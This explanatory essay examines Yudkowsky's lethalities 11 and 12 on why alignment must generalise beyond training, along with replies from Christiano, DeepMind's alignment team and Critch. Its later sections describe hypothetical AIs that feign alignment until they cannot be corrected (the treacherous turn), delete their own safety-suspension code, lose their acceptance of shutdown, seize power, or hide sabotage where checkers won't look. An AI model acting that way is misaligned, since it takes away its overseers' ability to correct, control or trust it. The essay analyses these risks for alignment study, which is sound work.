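# "There is no pivotal act this weak": Yudkowsky's lethalities 11 and 12 on generalisation, and the replies

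## What the two passages say

Lethalities 11 and 12 come from Yudkowsky's numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with abilities at least as broad as a human's) will kill everyone. In lethality 11, he claims that "There is no pivotal act this weak", meaning that no ability an AI could acquire through safe, cheap, endlessly repeated practice would be enough to save the world, so anyone who hopes to save it with an AI must rely on the AI to work and stay harmless in conditions far from those of its training. In lethality 12, he claims that greater intelligence is itself such a change of conditions, and he calls the move from a lower level of intelligence to a high one "a drastic shift in distribution".

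Eliezer Yudkowsky posted *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* on the discussion forum LessWrong on 5 June 2022. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, which hosts both the 2022 text and a later, edited version on its site. Replies include one by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano from 19 June 2022 and one by DeepMind's alignment team from 12 August.

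The 2022 text, MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, has 43 lethalities. Yudkowsky calls it "a poorly organized list of individual rants", and the entries do overlap and depend on one another, so a reader who takes one out of context can easily misread it. Three remarks on scope precede the list, and one of them defines success. Alignment usually means that an AI pursues what its builders intend, but Yudkowsky asks for much less. He would accept an AGI that carried out some enormous engineering task with a less than fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. "If there are any survivors, you solved alignment", he writes, and he thinks nearly all the difficulty lies in getting even that far.

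He also denies that any of this is impossible in principle. He claims that people are not on course to manage it in time, with the methods they have, on the first attempt that counts. An argument that alignment must be solvable somehow therefore does little to refute lethalities 11 and 12, since Yudkowsky agrees. A chatbot that is sometimes rude or disobedient is also weak evidence for them, because his standard for success is survival.

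### Training and its distribution

Both passages take the word "distribution" from machine learning. For example, suppose a phone app that names birds from photographs was trained on a hundred thousand pictures, nearly all taken in gardens in summer, with many blackbirds and few owls. The app's training distribution is the range of those pictures and how often each kind occurs. Someone then uses the app on a frozen estuary in January, where the light, the background and most of the birds are different. That difference is a distribution shift, and how the app performs there is its out-of-distribution generalisation. It may still recognise a blackbird in snow, but it may also label a wading bird a pigeon, with full confidence, because all it learned about pigeons was "grey, on pale ground". The makers could not have found out which result to expect by running more tests on garden photographs.

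An AI's ability and its alignment may not both carry over to situations unlike its training. Lethality 24, in both the original and MIRI's later edition, gives an example in which only the ability carries over. Someone trains a system that is good at arithmetic to hold, as a lone exception, that 222 + 222 = 555. Yudkowsky grants that training might produce this answer on problems like those in the training set, but he expects the exception to fail on very different problems, where the system's ordinary arithmetic still works. The exception stands for an AI's willingness to let people correct it, which he thinks conflicts with the rest of its reasoning in much the same way.

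Lethality 10 applies the idea to alignment. Nobody can train an AI by letting it try lethal actions and marking the fatal ones wrong, so the training has to happen at a weaker, safer level. Any alignment this produces must then carry over to the dangerous level.

"Safe" here means passively safe, or harmless because the system is too weak to do serious damage, whatever its aims. Yudkowsky's example in lethality 5 is a sponge. He argues there that building a weak system and stopping achieves nothing, because a rival (he names Facebook AI Research) will build a stronger one a few months later.

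Lethality 3 explains why the step from safe to dangerous must succeed the first time. The first critical try is the first time anyone runs an AI at a level where misalignment would be fatal and impossible to correct afterwards. One of Yudkowsky's examples is a system that is smart enough to build nanotechnology and has permission to do so. Joe Carlsmith's *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024) ties the idea to the first point, if there is one, at which AIs could kill or disempower all humans if they tried.

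Yudkowsky wrote that "We can gather all sorts of information beforehand from less powerful systems", though people sometimes take lethality 3 to mean that nobody can learn anything beforehand. He doubts that the information will be enough. A critical try is also different from a deadline, as a commenter pointed out under *Irretrievability, or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky's 2026 post on the same subject. An asteroid heading for Earth sets a deadline, but with enough warning people could launch one mission, watch it fail and launch another. A shield close to Earth would be a critical try, because nobody could test it until the asteroid arrived.

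### The pivotal act

Yudkowsky argues in lethality 6 that if a weak system achieves nothing and rivals keep building their own, whoever gets AGI first has to carry out a pivotal act. This is a single large action, done with an AI, that stops anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world.

The term "pivotal act" is older than the list, and the people who use it try to keep it narrow. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* quotes the reference definition, actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later", and warns against stretching it. Stretching it is tempting because one can argue that almost any useful technology helps a little. A wiki entry, *Pivotal act*, gives as a non-example an AI that makes dramatic progress in proving theorems without explaining the results to people. It is unclear how anyone would use such an AI to stop the next AGI project.

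Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs". GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips on which developers train and run most large AI models. The same *Pivotal act* entry quotes a fuller, earlier version from a dialogue between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo: "Build self-replicating open-air nanosystems and use them (only) to melt all GPUs." The alignment problem is getting the AI to do "only" that, because self-copying machines that can find and melt every GPU on Earth could destroy a great deal else.

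Yudkowsky does not propose actually burning the GPUs. In the 2022 text he writes that the nanomachines would have to work in such a complicated environment that the task would be "needlessly difficult to align". He offers the example as "a mild overestimate for the rough power level" that a real pivotal act would take. Every real candidate he knows of is something people are unwilling to discuss in public, and he wanted an example he could disown. He explains that if burning the GPUs were not an overestimate, it would be the least powerful act that suffices and therefore the correct answer, and he could not deny advocating it. An engineering objection to the nanomachines therefore applies only to the example. To weaken the claim that no weak pivotal act exists, a critic would need an act that takes far less power and still suffices.

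A pivotal act may gain time without settling everything. In the comments on the LessWrong post of *AGI Ruin*, a reader asked how talk of burning GPUs fit with Yudkowsky's assurances that he would do nothing extreme. A first-person reply, evidently his, describes burning all GPUs in clusters larger than four, preventing new clusters, and coping with the governments and interest groups that would try to undo it. The writer says this would save the world "for an extended period of time", with new options open at the end of it, but adds that "No such option will be on the table".

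### What "this weak" means

A pivotal weak act would be a pivotal act that an AI too weak to be dangerous could carry out. In lethality 7, Yudkowsky argues that there are none, because any AI powerful enough to stop every other AGI project is too powerful to be safe through weakness. His example of something a weak AI could do is using GPT-4, then unreleased, to improve public debate by posting scientifically literate arguments on Twitter. He thinks this would be "cool" but wouldn't stop any other AGI project.

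The slogan in lethality 11 is easy to mistake for a repeat of lethality 7, and the idea has become less clear as people have repeated it. The reader who posted *Is this a weak pivotal act* had often seen the phrase "there are no weak pivotal acts" without finding an explanation, and had assumed that "weak" meant politically inoffensive. A reply explained that it meant safe because of weakness, as in lethality 7. *Summary of "AGI Ruin"*, another reader's condensed version, covers the point about weak acts but omits what lethality 11 adds to it.

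In lethality 11, though, "this weak" means trainable in safe, cheap, repeated runs. The phrase refers to the previous sentence, which is about cognitive machinery that does not generalise far beyond the range where it had "tons of training". Yudkowsky writes that such machinery could not build nanotechnology, because a million failed training runs would be too expensive. Right after the slogan, he adds that there is no known case where developers can "entrain a safe level of ability on a safe environment", with millions of cheap runs, and then use that ability to save the world and stop the next AGI project from destroying it two years later.

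Lethality 7 is about how much damage a system could do, and lethality 11 adds the question of how the system acquired its ability. To see the difference, suppose somebody had a cheap and perfectly faithful simulator of molecular engineering, and trained an AI in it for millions of runs until the AI could design working nanomachines. Lethality 7 would still hold, because the AI would be nowhere near passively safe. But the AI would have practised its decisive skill thoroughly, so lethality 11's objection that such training is too expensive would no longer apply.

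Strictly, the slogan would still hold even in this case, because Yudkowsky asked for a *safe* level of ability as well as cheap runs. Anyone who accepts lethality 7 has already accepted the slogan as literally worded. Lethality 11 adds a second reason why alignment has to extend beyond training, which is that practice must not only be safe but "probably also needs to be cheaper" than trying the real task. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, which appeared twelve days after the list and argues against one laboratory planning to act alone, quotes and endorses lethality 7. A reader could agree with it on that and still doubt that cheap practice must fall short. The replies to lethality 11 begin roughly from that doubt.

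The claim also weakens as the passage goes on. Yudkowsky first denies that any such act exists ("There is no pivotal act this weak"). Later in the same sentence he says there is "no known case", and in the next that such acts "aren't known, and not for want of people looking for them". A small community's failure to find one is some evidence that none exists, but much less than the opening claim requires. The claim works better as a challenge, which is how one reply in the discussion under *AGI Ruin* used it, demanding in capitals that an objector name an actual weak pivotal act.

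Lethalities 11 and 12 are worded the same in the 2022 text and in MIRI's later edition, last updated on 21 May 2025, but some other items differ. The later edition has "pivotal use" in lethalities 6 and 7 where the 2022 text has "pivotal act", so lethality 7 now ends "There are no pivotal weak uses." Lethality 11 still has "pivotal act", as does lethality 30, which concerns plans that humans cannot check. A closing note mentions an abridged last section, some added material and "various other edits", but gives no reason for the new word. The mixture looks like an unfinished revision, and nothing suggests that a "use" and an "act" are different things.

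### The wording of lethality 12

Lethality 12 is two sentences long. In the first, Yudkowsky asserts that the shift occurs and that it brings "new external options", meaning things a more intelligent system can do in the world that a less intelligent one could not, and "probably" even more "new internal choices and modes", meaning new ways for it to think. In the second, he concludes that some problems of a highly intelligent and dangerous system may stay hidden while the system is still weak enough to be safe, or may come back after "a first patch" seemed to have cured them.

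This stretches the ordinary idea of a distribution shift. With the bird app, the pictures changed while the app stayed the same. Here a change in the system can change the situation it faces even if the outside world stays the same, because part of any situation is what one can do about it. For example, a locked door presents a different situation to someone who has learned to pick locks.

In lethality 12, Yudkowsky states the shift as fact but says only that the resulting problems "may" happen. Read that way, the passage is hard to dispute, and a commenter under *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* treats it as a basic point meant for later entries to build on. The argument over lethality 12 is mostly about how strong a conclusion it supports, which depends on how much intelligence increases between the last safe training and the first dangerous use. Yudkowsky calls the shift "drastic" but doesn't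 say how large that increase is.

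## Yudkowsky's case that alignment must carry over to untested conditions

Lethality 11 packs several steps into one short paragraph and relies on neighbouring entries for most of its support. A reader who fills it in from those entries, which MIRI still publishes, gets roughly this argument:

1. Unless somebody stops them, rival projects will build an AGI that destroys the world within a few years of the first one. Stopping them takes an enormous act, which people cannot manage without an AI.
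2. Nobody can rehearse that act, because failed attempts cost too much and other people notice them.
3. The AI must therefore learn the ability it needs on cheaper tasks that differ from the act.
4. Its builders can train its alignment only on such tasks as well.
5. So its alignment has to carry over from those tasks to the act, across the same gap as its ability.

Yudkowsky leaves step 4 unstated, going straight from the lack of cheap practice to the conclusion that alignment must generalise "way out of the training distribution". The missing step is reasonable, since a situation cheap and safe enough for training alignment could usually be used to train ability too. But "the same gap" only means the same difference in circumstances. In an unfamiliar situation, an AI might find it much easier or much harder to keep sparing people than to keep designing machines that work, and nothing in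 lethality 11 settles which.

The claim that people need an AI to carry out a pivotal act goes back at least to 2021, when Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed it in their dialogue on how hard alignment is. Yudkowsky expected that, at best, only a few groups would have AGI for three months to two years. He reasoned that if saving the world in that period didn't require superintelligence, people could do it already, and he knew of no way they could.

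In the same conversation, Yudkowsky described a hypothetical exception. Suppose aliens promised to hand over an aligned superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a problem in number theory. Then someone might save the world with a "shallow mind" that had memorised many patterns of proof through self-play. Computers can check proofs easily, so this AI could fail millions of times without hurting anybody, and its final task would closely resemble its practice. Yudkowsky thought this plausible, though not certain to work. His objection to real proposals is that no one is offering such a bargain, so this part of lethality 11 depends more on what tasks the world offers than on how minds work.

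Yudkowsky rules out rehearsal, writing that "You don't get 1000 failed tries at burning all GPUs". People would notice, even if each failure did no other harm. Repeated attempts at nanotechnology would be too expensive. To illustrate the time involved with invented figures, a million attempts at one day each would take one laboratory about 2,700 years. A thousand laboratories working in parallel would still need nearly three years, and Yudkowsky allows only two before the next project catches up.

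One way around this would be for the AI to write a plan and for people to check it before anyone acts on it. Yudkowsky rejects this in lethality 30. He argues that any plan people couldn't have made themselves will depend on facts about the world that they don't know, so they can't work out all its effects. This is a strong claim, because checking an answer is often far easier than finding it, as with the ABC proof. His argument requires real-world plans to be unlike proofs in that respect.

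Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, reaches the same conclusion with a shorter argument in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). He writes that if the AI's job is to do new science, then "pretty much everything you want from the AI is out-of-distribution".

### Why cost is a separate reason from safety

The argument from cost would hold even if the argument from safety, in lethality 10, did not. If a containment system ensured that no failed attempt at nanotechnology could hurt anyone, developers could safely train on the real task. But they would still have to pay for every attempt and wait for the result, so they would do most of the training on something cheaper.

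The perfect simulator of molecular engineering was the reverse case. Yudkowsky thinks that just looking at a much smarter AI's outputs would probably be enough for people to lose control of it. Anyone who hopes to avoid the gap therefore needs training that is safe, cheap and close to the final task. He hedges the requirement about cost but not the one about safety.

### Two barrels

Yudkowsky gives no examples in lethality 12, but he had supplied them some years earlier in *Context disaster*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia where he wrote a good deal about alignment. He was answering the philosopher John Danaher, whose "safety test objection" to predictions of catastrophe was that developers could test an AI rigorously in a restricted environment and release it only if it proved friendly.

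Yudkowsky compares such tests to drawing balls from a barrel. Somebody who draws at random from barrel A can predict further draws from it with a known degree of confidence, but has no statistical guarantee about barrel B. Barrel A stands for an AI that is weak or confined, and barrel B for the same AI once it is stronger or free to act.

Suppose a developer runs an AI a million times, in situations picked at random from one distribution, and never sees it do harm (the figures here are illustrative, not Yudkowsky's). If the chance of harm on each run were *p*, the probability of a million clean runs would be (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, which falls below 5 per cent once *p* exceeds about 3 in a million. The developer can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3 in a million, as long as the situations keep coming from the same distribution.

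Now suppose that after release, one situation in a thousand gives the AI a real chance to seize power, and that no such situation arose in training. The old bound still holds for the other 999 if they resemble the training. In the remaining one, the chance of harm could be anything from 0 to 1, and the million clean runs don't narrow that range. The overall rate could therefore be anywhere from close to zero to about 1 in 1,000, which is more than three hundred times the bound.

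A difference between barrels doesn't show that their contents differ in any way that matters. Yudkowsky's example is the mass of an electron before and after 1 January 2017. The two periods are strictly separate barrels, but nobody expects the mass to change. He accepts that he needs particular reasons to distrust the step from weak AI to strong AI, and he sorts them into three classes, which he calls "more options, more problems", the "treacherous turn" and "revving into the red". These match the wording of lethality 12 fairly well, although he doesn't mention the older entry in it.

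### New external options, and faults that return

Yudkowsky illustrates "more options, more problems" with a story he calls "extremely oversimplified", about an AI whose builders want it to make people happy and train it to produce smiles. While the AI is weak, it can only make people smile by doing its assigned tasks well. Later it acquires some simple robots and discovers tickling, which the programmers stop. Then it learns enough about people to think of giving them heroin, and eventually it can fill the galaxies with microscopic smiling faces. The invented scores below show how the AI could choose each of these actions without its goal changing.

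| Option | Smiles, as the AI counts them (*U*) | Value to people (*V*) | What the AI needs first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the assigned tasks well | 100 | +10 | Nothing new |
| Tickle people | 300 | −5 | Simple robots |
| Give people heroin | 10,000 | −1,000 | A good understanding of people |
| Make molecular smiling faces | 10³⁰ | Extinction | Nanotechnology |

Arbital also has a semi-formal version. In slightly shortened notation, it uses these symbols:

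- *V* is a utility function, or numerical score for outcomes, that represents what people truly value. A score of 0 means an outcome as good as never running the AI.
- *U* is the AI's own utility function, which here counts smiles.
- *t* is a time during development, and *u* is a later time when the AI is more capable.
- π is a policy, meaning a course of action. Π₁ is the narrow set of policies that the AI can understand and invent at time *t*, and Π₂ is the wider set at time *u*.
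- Pₜ stands for the probabilities that the AI assigns at time *t*, and Qₜ for those that its programmers assign. Pᵤ stands for the AI's probabilities at time *u*.
- E(V | π; Pₜ) is the expected value of *V* if the AI follows policy π, according to the probabilities Pₜ.
- π₁ is the best policy the AI can find in Π₁, judged by its expected *U* at time *t*. π₂ is the best it can find in Π₂, judged by its expected *U* at time *u*.

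"More options, more problems" then occurs when all three of these hold:

- E(V | π₁; Qₜ) > 0
- E(V | π₁; Pₜ) > 0
- E(V | π₂; Pᵤ) < 0

In words, the programmers and the AI both expect the AI's early choice to be good for people, and they may well be right. Later the AI picks from a longer list, and by its own estimate the new choice leaves people worse off than if nobody had ever run the AI. With the smiles AI, π₁ is doing the assigned tasks and π₂ might be giving people heroin. *U* stays the same and only the set of options changes, which is what Yudkowsky means in lethality 12 by "new external options".

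Longer lists also tend to make the mismatch worse. When *U* is an imperfect proxy for *V*, the options that score highest on *U* tend to be those where *U* most overstates *V*. Yudkowsky calls this Goodhart's Curse. A list of four options may contain no bad overstatements, but a list of a trillion probably contains some extreme ones.

The tickling episode shows how a fault can return after a first patch. The programmers remove the AI's desire to tickle, so its best option is again to do its tasks, and it seems fixed. But they have removed only one way of getting smiles, and the AI still counts smiles. When heroin becomes available, the same tendency reappears in a form that nobody has blocked. Yudkowsky thinks a system that needed such patches is especially likely to need more later, when it is better at finding the gaps.

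### Hidden intentions and new ways of thinking

A treacherous turn changes only the sign of the middle condition, which becomes E(V | π₁; Pₜ) < 0. The AI already expects its present course to end badly for people, while its programmers still expect it to end well. In the story, the AI thinks of using heroin to produce smiles and realises that its programmers would alter its goal if it tried. It holds back and behaves as reassuringly as it can, because it will produce more smiles in the long run if they leave it alone.

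The programmers' own estimate is positive in both cases, so they cannot tell from what they have seen which case they are in. Yudkowsky compares this to dealing with a man who is due to hand over a billion dollars on Wednesday but who, if he is a con man, could steal ten billion instead. Asking him for five-dollar bills on Tuesday would not test his honesty, because a con man would hand them over too.

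"Revving into the red" covers the remaining cases and comes closest to the "new internal choices and modes" of lethality 12. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI considers simpler explanations of the world more probable. At first it thinks only of ordinary explanations and behaves sensibly. A more intelligent version also thinks of universes that are slightly more complicated but unimaginably larger, and tiny chances of enormous effects start to dominate its decisions. In another example, programmers install code that suspends the AI whenever it has a certain kind of bad thought. The code works throughout development, but a more advanced version of the AI later reflects on what the code is for and deletes it.

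The inequalities apply only to an AI that behaves coherently enough to be described as having a utility function, which Yudkowsky assumes for the sake of argument. He also limits the argument to outward behaviour, and allows that people might get good evidence by recording an AI's thoughts if they could catch its first intention to hide them.

### From "must carry over" to "will not"

Even if every step above is right, lethalities 11 and 12 establish only that alignment must carry over to untested conditions, not that it will fail to. One commenter discussing *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* observed that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Yudkowsky argues for failure in other entries, which a reader could reject while accepting lethalities 11 and 12 in full.

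In lethality 13, he argues that many alignment problems will not appear on their own while AIs are weak. His example is an AI that changes its behaviour to look more aligned than it is. Nobody knows how early this problem appears relative to the others, so he guesses, acknowledging his ignorance, that it comes about halfway. Around half of the problems would then first appear after it does. The estimate rests on this one example.

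The example, deception, also appeared earlier than a reader of lethality 13 might expect. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), an introduction written mainly by Bensinger, cites tests in which AIs that were not yet dangerous deceived their evaluators, rather incompetently, so developers have had a chance to study deception in advance. By Yudkowsky's estimate, though, the half of the problems that appear later than deception would still be to come.

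Yudkowsky considers deliberately provoking problems early. For that to be enough, developers would have to foresee every dangerous problem, produce each one in a weak system, and find solutions there that still work in a strong one. He writes that this "sounds possibly kinda hard".

Lethality 14 is about problems that may appear only once the AI is fully dangerous, for example when it has a real opportunity to kill its programmers and take over. People can simulate that opportunity and train the AI not to take it. Yudkowsky expects such training to leave a patchwork of local corrections that would fail in a far more intelligent system with very different thoughts. He adds that the operators would also be in unfamiliar conditions, so their methods might fail.

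Lethality 21 gives a more general reason to expect ability to carry over better than alignment. If an AI has a false belief about how steel bends, its bridges fall down and training corrects the belief. But if it values smiles where its builders wanted it to value happiness, no result counts against the wrong goal as long as the two go together in training. In Yudkowsky's phrase, reality "hits back" at false beliefs, but not at goals that merely fit the training cases. He concludes that "Capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far."

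Yudkowsky's evidence is human evolution. Natural selection optimised our ancestors only for leaving descendants, and it produced people who can land on the Moon and who use contraception.

In 2022, soon after the list came out, Nate Soares, also of MIRI, built on this in *A central AI alignment problem*. He predicted a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI starts to perform strongly far outside its training while its alignment fails. He compares good reasoning to a well that systems slide into, because many different kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to reason accurately. An AI's goals, in his view, can vary independently of its reasoning, and nothing comparable pulls them towards what people want. A system that reasons accurately will also recognise that being shut down would interfere with its goals, so better reasoning tends to undo any training to accept shutdown.

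Soares imagines a company called OpenMind that trains AIs in video games and simulations. The AIs follow instructions in English, let designated characters remove them from a game, avoid strip-mining in Minecraft and answer moral questions correctly. The company concludes that alignment was easy. Then one system takes the "sharp left turn", and its training to accept shutdown fails to carry over, although its training against wishful thinking does. Soares says none of this requires an AI to rewrite itself, since humans surpassed chimpanzees without rewriting themselves.

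The case for the turn is weaker than the case for the gap. Soares admits that he is "flatly summarizing" his view rather than arguing for it, and he relies heavily on one example, human evolution, which differs from AI training in many ways. He also says that good answers to moral questions wouldn't reassure him, and that most of the warning evidence he expects has already appeared. That is candid, but it leaves few observations that could count against him before it is too late. He names two that might, which are a proper technical understanding of intelligence and AIs that pass certain levels of ability without any turn.

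A commenter under Soares's post used an analogy from physics to question a claim about deep structure, and I think this is the right kind of doubt to raise. Matter and energy are the same thing, but people who learned to harness vast amounts of energy did not learn to make that much matter, because the conversion rate is so unfavourable. Skill at science and the stubborn pursuit of goals might likewise share a structure and still emerge at very different times. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a later review of the dispute, also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalises further than ability. It still reaches a mostly pessimistic conclusion, and it attributes part of the disagreement to how much supervision each side expects the AI to have.

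### The 2025 restatements

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), where they distinguish Before from After. Before, the AI can neither kill everyone nor resist attempts to change its goals. After, it would succeed if it tried to kill everyone, so it must never try. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to the book, they write that alignment achieved Before must "carry over to different conditions".

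They compare testing an AI to making a co-worker, Bob, the mock dictator of a town to see whether he could be trusted with a country. The test is poor because the townspeople are watching and can still beat him up. They also consider tricking a weak AI into believing it could take over, but they say an AI "dumb enough to be fooled" by fake weapons is not the AI that will one day understand real ones. Any theory that connects the two gets its first full test when the real opportunity arrives.

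As a warning about theories, they cite Newtonian mechanics, which passed an enormous number of tests but would have misdirected a spacecraft travelling near the speed of light. The only early hints of this failure were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit.

The new terms were partly meant to prevent the misunderstanding that the argument depends on a sudden jump in ability. In the discussion that included the remark about Australia, the opening commenter, evidently Yudkowsky, insists that "Continuous motion between those points does not change the need to generalize across them."

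The bigger change is that the pivotal act is gone. *Resources for Chapter 10*, another part of the online supplement, defines the alignment of a superintelligence as getting useful work from it "reliably and without causing a catastrophe", with no mention of stopping rivals. Lethality 11's argument from cost is largely gone too. In 2022, the gap was so wide partly because someone had to use an AI for an enormous task that nobody could practise. In the 2025 version, the gap comes from the AI's power alone, whatever its builders want it for. This argument is closer to lethalities 10 and 12, and it no longer depends on whether a weak pivotal act exists.

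MIRI's recommendation changed as well. In lethality 4, Yudkowsky wrote that restraint by the leading developers would only buy time unless hardware and software progress both stopped completely worldwide, which he assumed would not happen. In *The Problem*, MIRI asks for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence and for an "off switch", meaning the monitoring and legal machinery to shut down advanced AI projects. Governments would then do much of what a pivotal act was supposed to have an AI do. If they succeeded, the first step of lethality 11 would no longer hold, because nobody would need a powerful AI to stop other AI projects. Lethality 12 would still apply to anyone who eventually built a powerful AI.

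## Reply to lethality 11: large tasks can be built from practised ones

Paul Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), published two weeks after the list, gives the most direct answer to lethality 11. It begins with nineteen points of agreement, among them that powerful AIs have a good chance of deliberately and permanently disempowering humanity, and that no current alignment plan is especially likely to work without a lot of revision. A longer list of disagreements follows, which Christiano describes as "mostly stated without argument", and in the fifteenth he responds to lethality 11 by number.

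Christiano expects the first AIs that transform technology to train on small tasks with short feedback loops, then combine those skills in large collaborative projects. Many people would be involved at first, and fewer as automation spreads. He writes that Yudkowsky is "not engaging with the kind of system that is likely to be built" when he dismisses the step from safe practice to nanotechnology.

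Human engineering already works roughly this way. Engineers practise calculating loads, choosing alloys and testing joints, rather than designing a thousand whole airliners, and they design a new airliner by doing many thousands of these familiar jobs. If AI projects go the same way, the gap between training and the real task may be small even if Yudkowsky is right that the AI must learn on cheaper tasks, because the real task would consist mostly of pieces that resemble the practice.

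Short tasks also weaken the argument from cost. A thousand copies of an AI could make a million ten-minute attempts in about a week.

Combining the practised tasks is harder to practise. An airliner can fail because of the way its parts interact, even when each part has passed its own tests. This is one reason manufacturers fly prototypes before airliners carry passengers. Lethality 11 is about a project whose finished product gets no such test before it is used.

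Errors also add up. Suppose, with invented figures, that a project has 1,000 steps and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of going wrong. The chance that every step is right is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If somebody checks each step, catches 99 errors in 100 and has the faulty steps redone, the chance rises to about 99 per cent. Composition on this scale therefore depends on good checking, which Christiano discusses in his disagreement 19. Yudkowsky doubts that people could verify what an AI proposes, and Christiano thinks Yudkowsky is probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He writes that in research and development, verification is much easier than generation "in virtually every domain".

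That calculation assumes errors are accidental. An AI that wanted the project to fail in a particular way would put its errors where the checkers were least likely to look, and only one would have to go unnoticed. Experience with checking honest colleagues is therefore weaker evidence about this case than Christiano's remark suggests, but it does count against Yudkowsky's general claim that people can't check anything powerful enough to matter.

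### Help before the danger

In disagreement 7, Christiano says he thinks AIs will become useful for alignment research before they become catastrophically dangerous. He expects them to make small contributions, such as suggesting ideas, noticing problems with them and proposing changes, well before they can double the pace of AI research. By the time they can double it, he expects them to speed up alignment research greatly as well. He grants that this "doesn't make the problem go away", since AIs might fail at alignment just as people have. He concludes only that an AI that speeds up the development of dangerous systems should also speed up the work of making them safe, so one can't assume that dangerous systems will arrive without any progress on safety.

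This is in some tension with his point about short feedback loops. Training works best where a program can score the result, and much of the research on making AIs more capable can be scored this way, for example by measuring whether code runs faster. Nobody has a program that scores whether a theory of an AI's motives will still be true of a much stronger AI. The method Christiano describes could therefore speed up the dangerous work more than the safety work. Some safety tasks are short and easy to score, though, such as spotting cheating in a record of what an AI did. Some also need little computing power, so automated researchers can try many ideas.

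In disagreement 5, Christiano rejects the idea of a pivotal act. He thinks aligned AIs could shorten the dangerous period through several steps, none of which has to save the world alone. They could advance alignment research, demonstrate convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is, and use up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. Free energy here means unexploited opportunities, such as badly defended computers or easy profits. If aligned systems have already secured the computers and taken the profits, an unaligned AI has less to grow on.

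On this view, a critic of lethality 11 doesn't have to name one weak act that would suffice, as Yudkowsky's supporters ask. Christiano declines to name one because he thinks the search for single acts produces "unrealistic stories of the future". This makes his proposal harder to test, since a list of helpful activities may add up to safety or fall well short of it, and he gives no estimate of their combined effect.

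### Eight opinions from DeepMind

Two months after the list, some alignment researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022). Eight of them rated their agreement with each lethality and added anonymous comments. They sorted the ratings in each row from agreement to disagreement, so readers can't trace one person's answers from row to row. All eight had read the original list at some point, but some answered from one- or two-sentence summaries.

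The team also noticed that people often accepted an argument as stated but disagreed about how much risk it implied, and a single rating couldn't record both. The comments are therefore more informative than the ratings, though only some of the eight commented on any given item.

Lethality 6, that somebody must carry out a pivotal act, was among the four items that drew the most disagreement. The team thought the period of acute risk has to end, but rejected the assumption that a few people would end it with one discrete, unilateral action. One member mostly agreed with the item, but thought an understandable strategy on a human timescale was probably enough. Another wrote that people could end the risk period without an AGI. Contrary to Yudkowsky, the longest comment's writer expected a tiny group to want an extremely ambitious and dangerous AGI, and the vast majority of the world to prefer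 more limited systems. On that view, an AGI would be better used to explain the risks of misalignment or to devise better regulation.

Lethality 7, that there are no weak pivotal acts, was one of the items that most divided the team. Three comments each agreed with it conditionally, for example if "pivotal act" means a discrete and powerful action, or if the aim is to prevent any other AGI from ever existing. The fourth disagreed and suggested that there might be engineering solutions that don't need a highly capable general agent.

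Lethality 11 drew three comments under the heading "Sim to real is hard". One person agreed and called it an instance of lethality 7, which is how "There is no pivotal act this weak" reads if one ignores the point about easily repeated practice. Another accepted that many important tasks will never have safe environments where a system can do millions of runs, but objected to the pivotal act framing. The third mostly disagreed, because "debate with interpretability could achieve this if it succeeds".

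In debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers in front of a judge, usually a person, and training rewards the one that persuades the judge. Proponents hope that a false argument will contain a weak step and that the opponent will point it out, so that the judge can settle a question too large to examine in full. Interpretability means working out what an AI is computing from its internal states, and the judge could use it to catch a debater that is hiding something. Each debate is short, cheap to run and fairly safe, so an AI could take part in millions. If the skill carried over to debates about alignment research or about how to restrain dangerous projects, it would be the kind of ability that Yudkowsky, in lethality 11, says nobody knows of. But the comment is one line long and conditional ("if it succeeds"), so it describes a research programme that might produce a counterexample.

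About a year later, the survey's organiser expected the overall pattern to hold, perhaps with some movement towards disagreement with Yudkowsky. The organiser had become somewhat more hopeful about global cooperation, and thought AI's ability to deceive and manipulate seemed so far to lag a little behind its usefulness for alignment, though "this could change in the future". The survey covered only eight members of one company's team, a small and unusual sample, and other laboratories didn't repeat it.

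### Acts and processes

One respondent dislikes the pivotal act framing, and the AI researcher Andrew Critch had made a similar case against it before Yudkowsky's list appeared. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), Critch examines an argument he had heard from dozens of people. According to this argument, AGI could cause human extinction, and if the first group to build it safely lets other projects continue, one of them will probably do so. The first group should therefore use its AGI to destroy its competitors' hardware.

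Critch accepts both premises, with a small change of wording, but rejects the conclusion. He argues that a company close to AGI will probably develop other surprising abilities first. It can show these to influential outsiders who had not believed them possible, and those outsiders can help bring in regulation. He doesn't object to humanity developing tools to shut down runaway AI in an emergency, but he doesn't want AGI companies planning to build and use them.

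He also thinks the plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. A laboratory that means to disable its rivals has to hire people who will tolerate a hostile stance towards everyone else. When staff leave, outsiders learn of the plan. Competitors then fear for their property and even their safety, so they hurry and take more risks. Christiano adds, in his disagreement 6, that enough power to restrict everyone's computers would also let a laboratory dictate a new world order, and that governments would see this and respond.

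In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch distinguishes an outcome from the way people reach it. His example of a pivotal outcome is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes far more secure and a network of devices can use electromagnetic pulses to disable hardware that appears to be running rogue AIs. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if many states and companies each designed, installed or approved a part of it. Critch thinks the process is safer because it doesn't change the whole world at once, and easier because it alarms fewer people.

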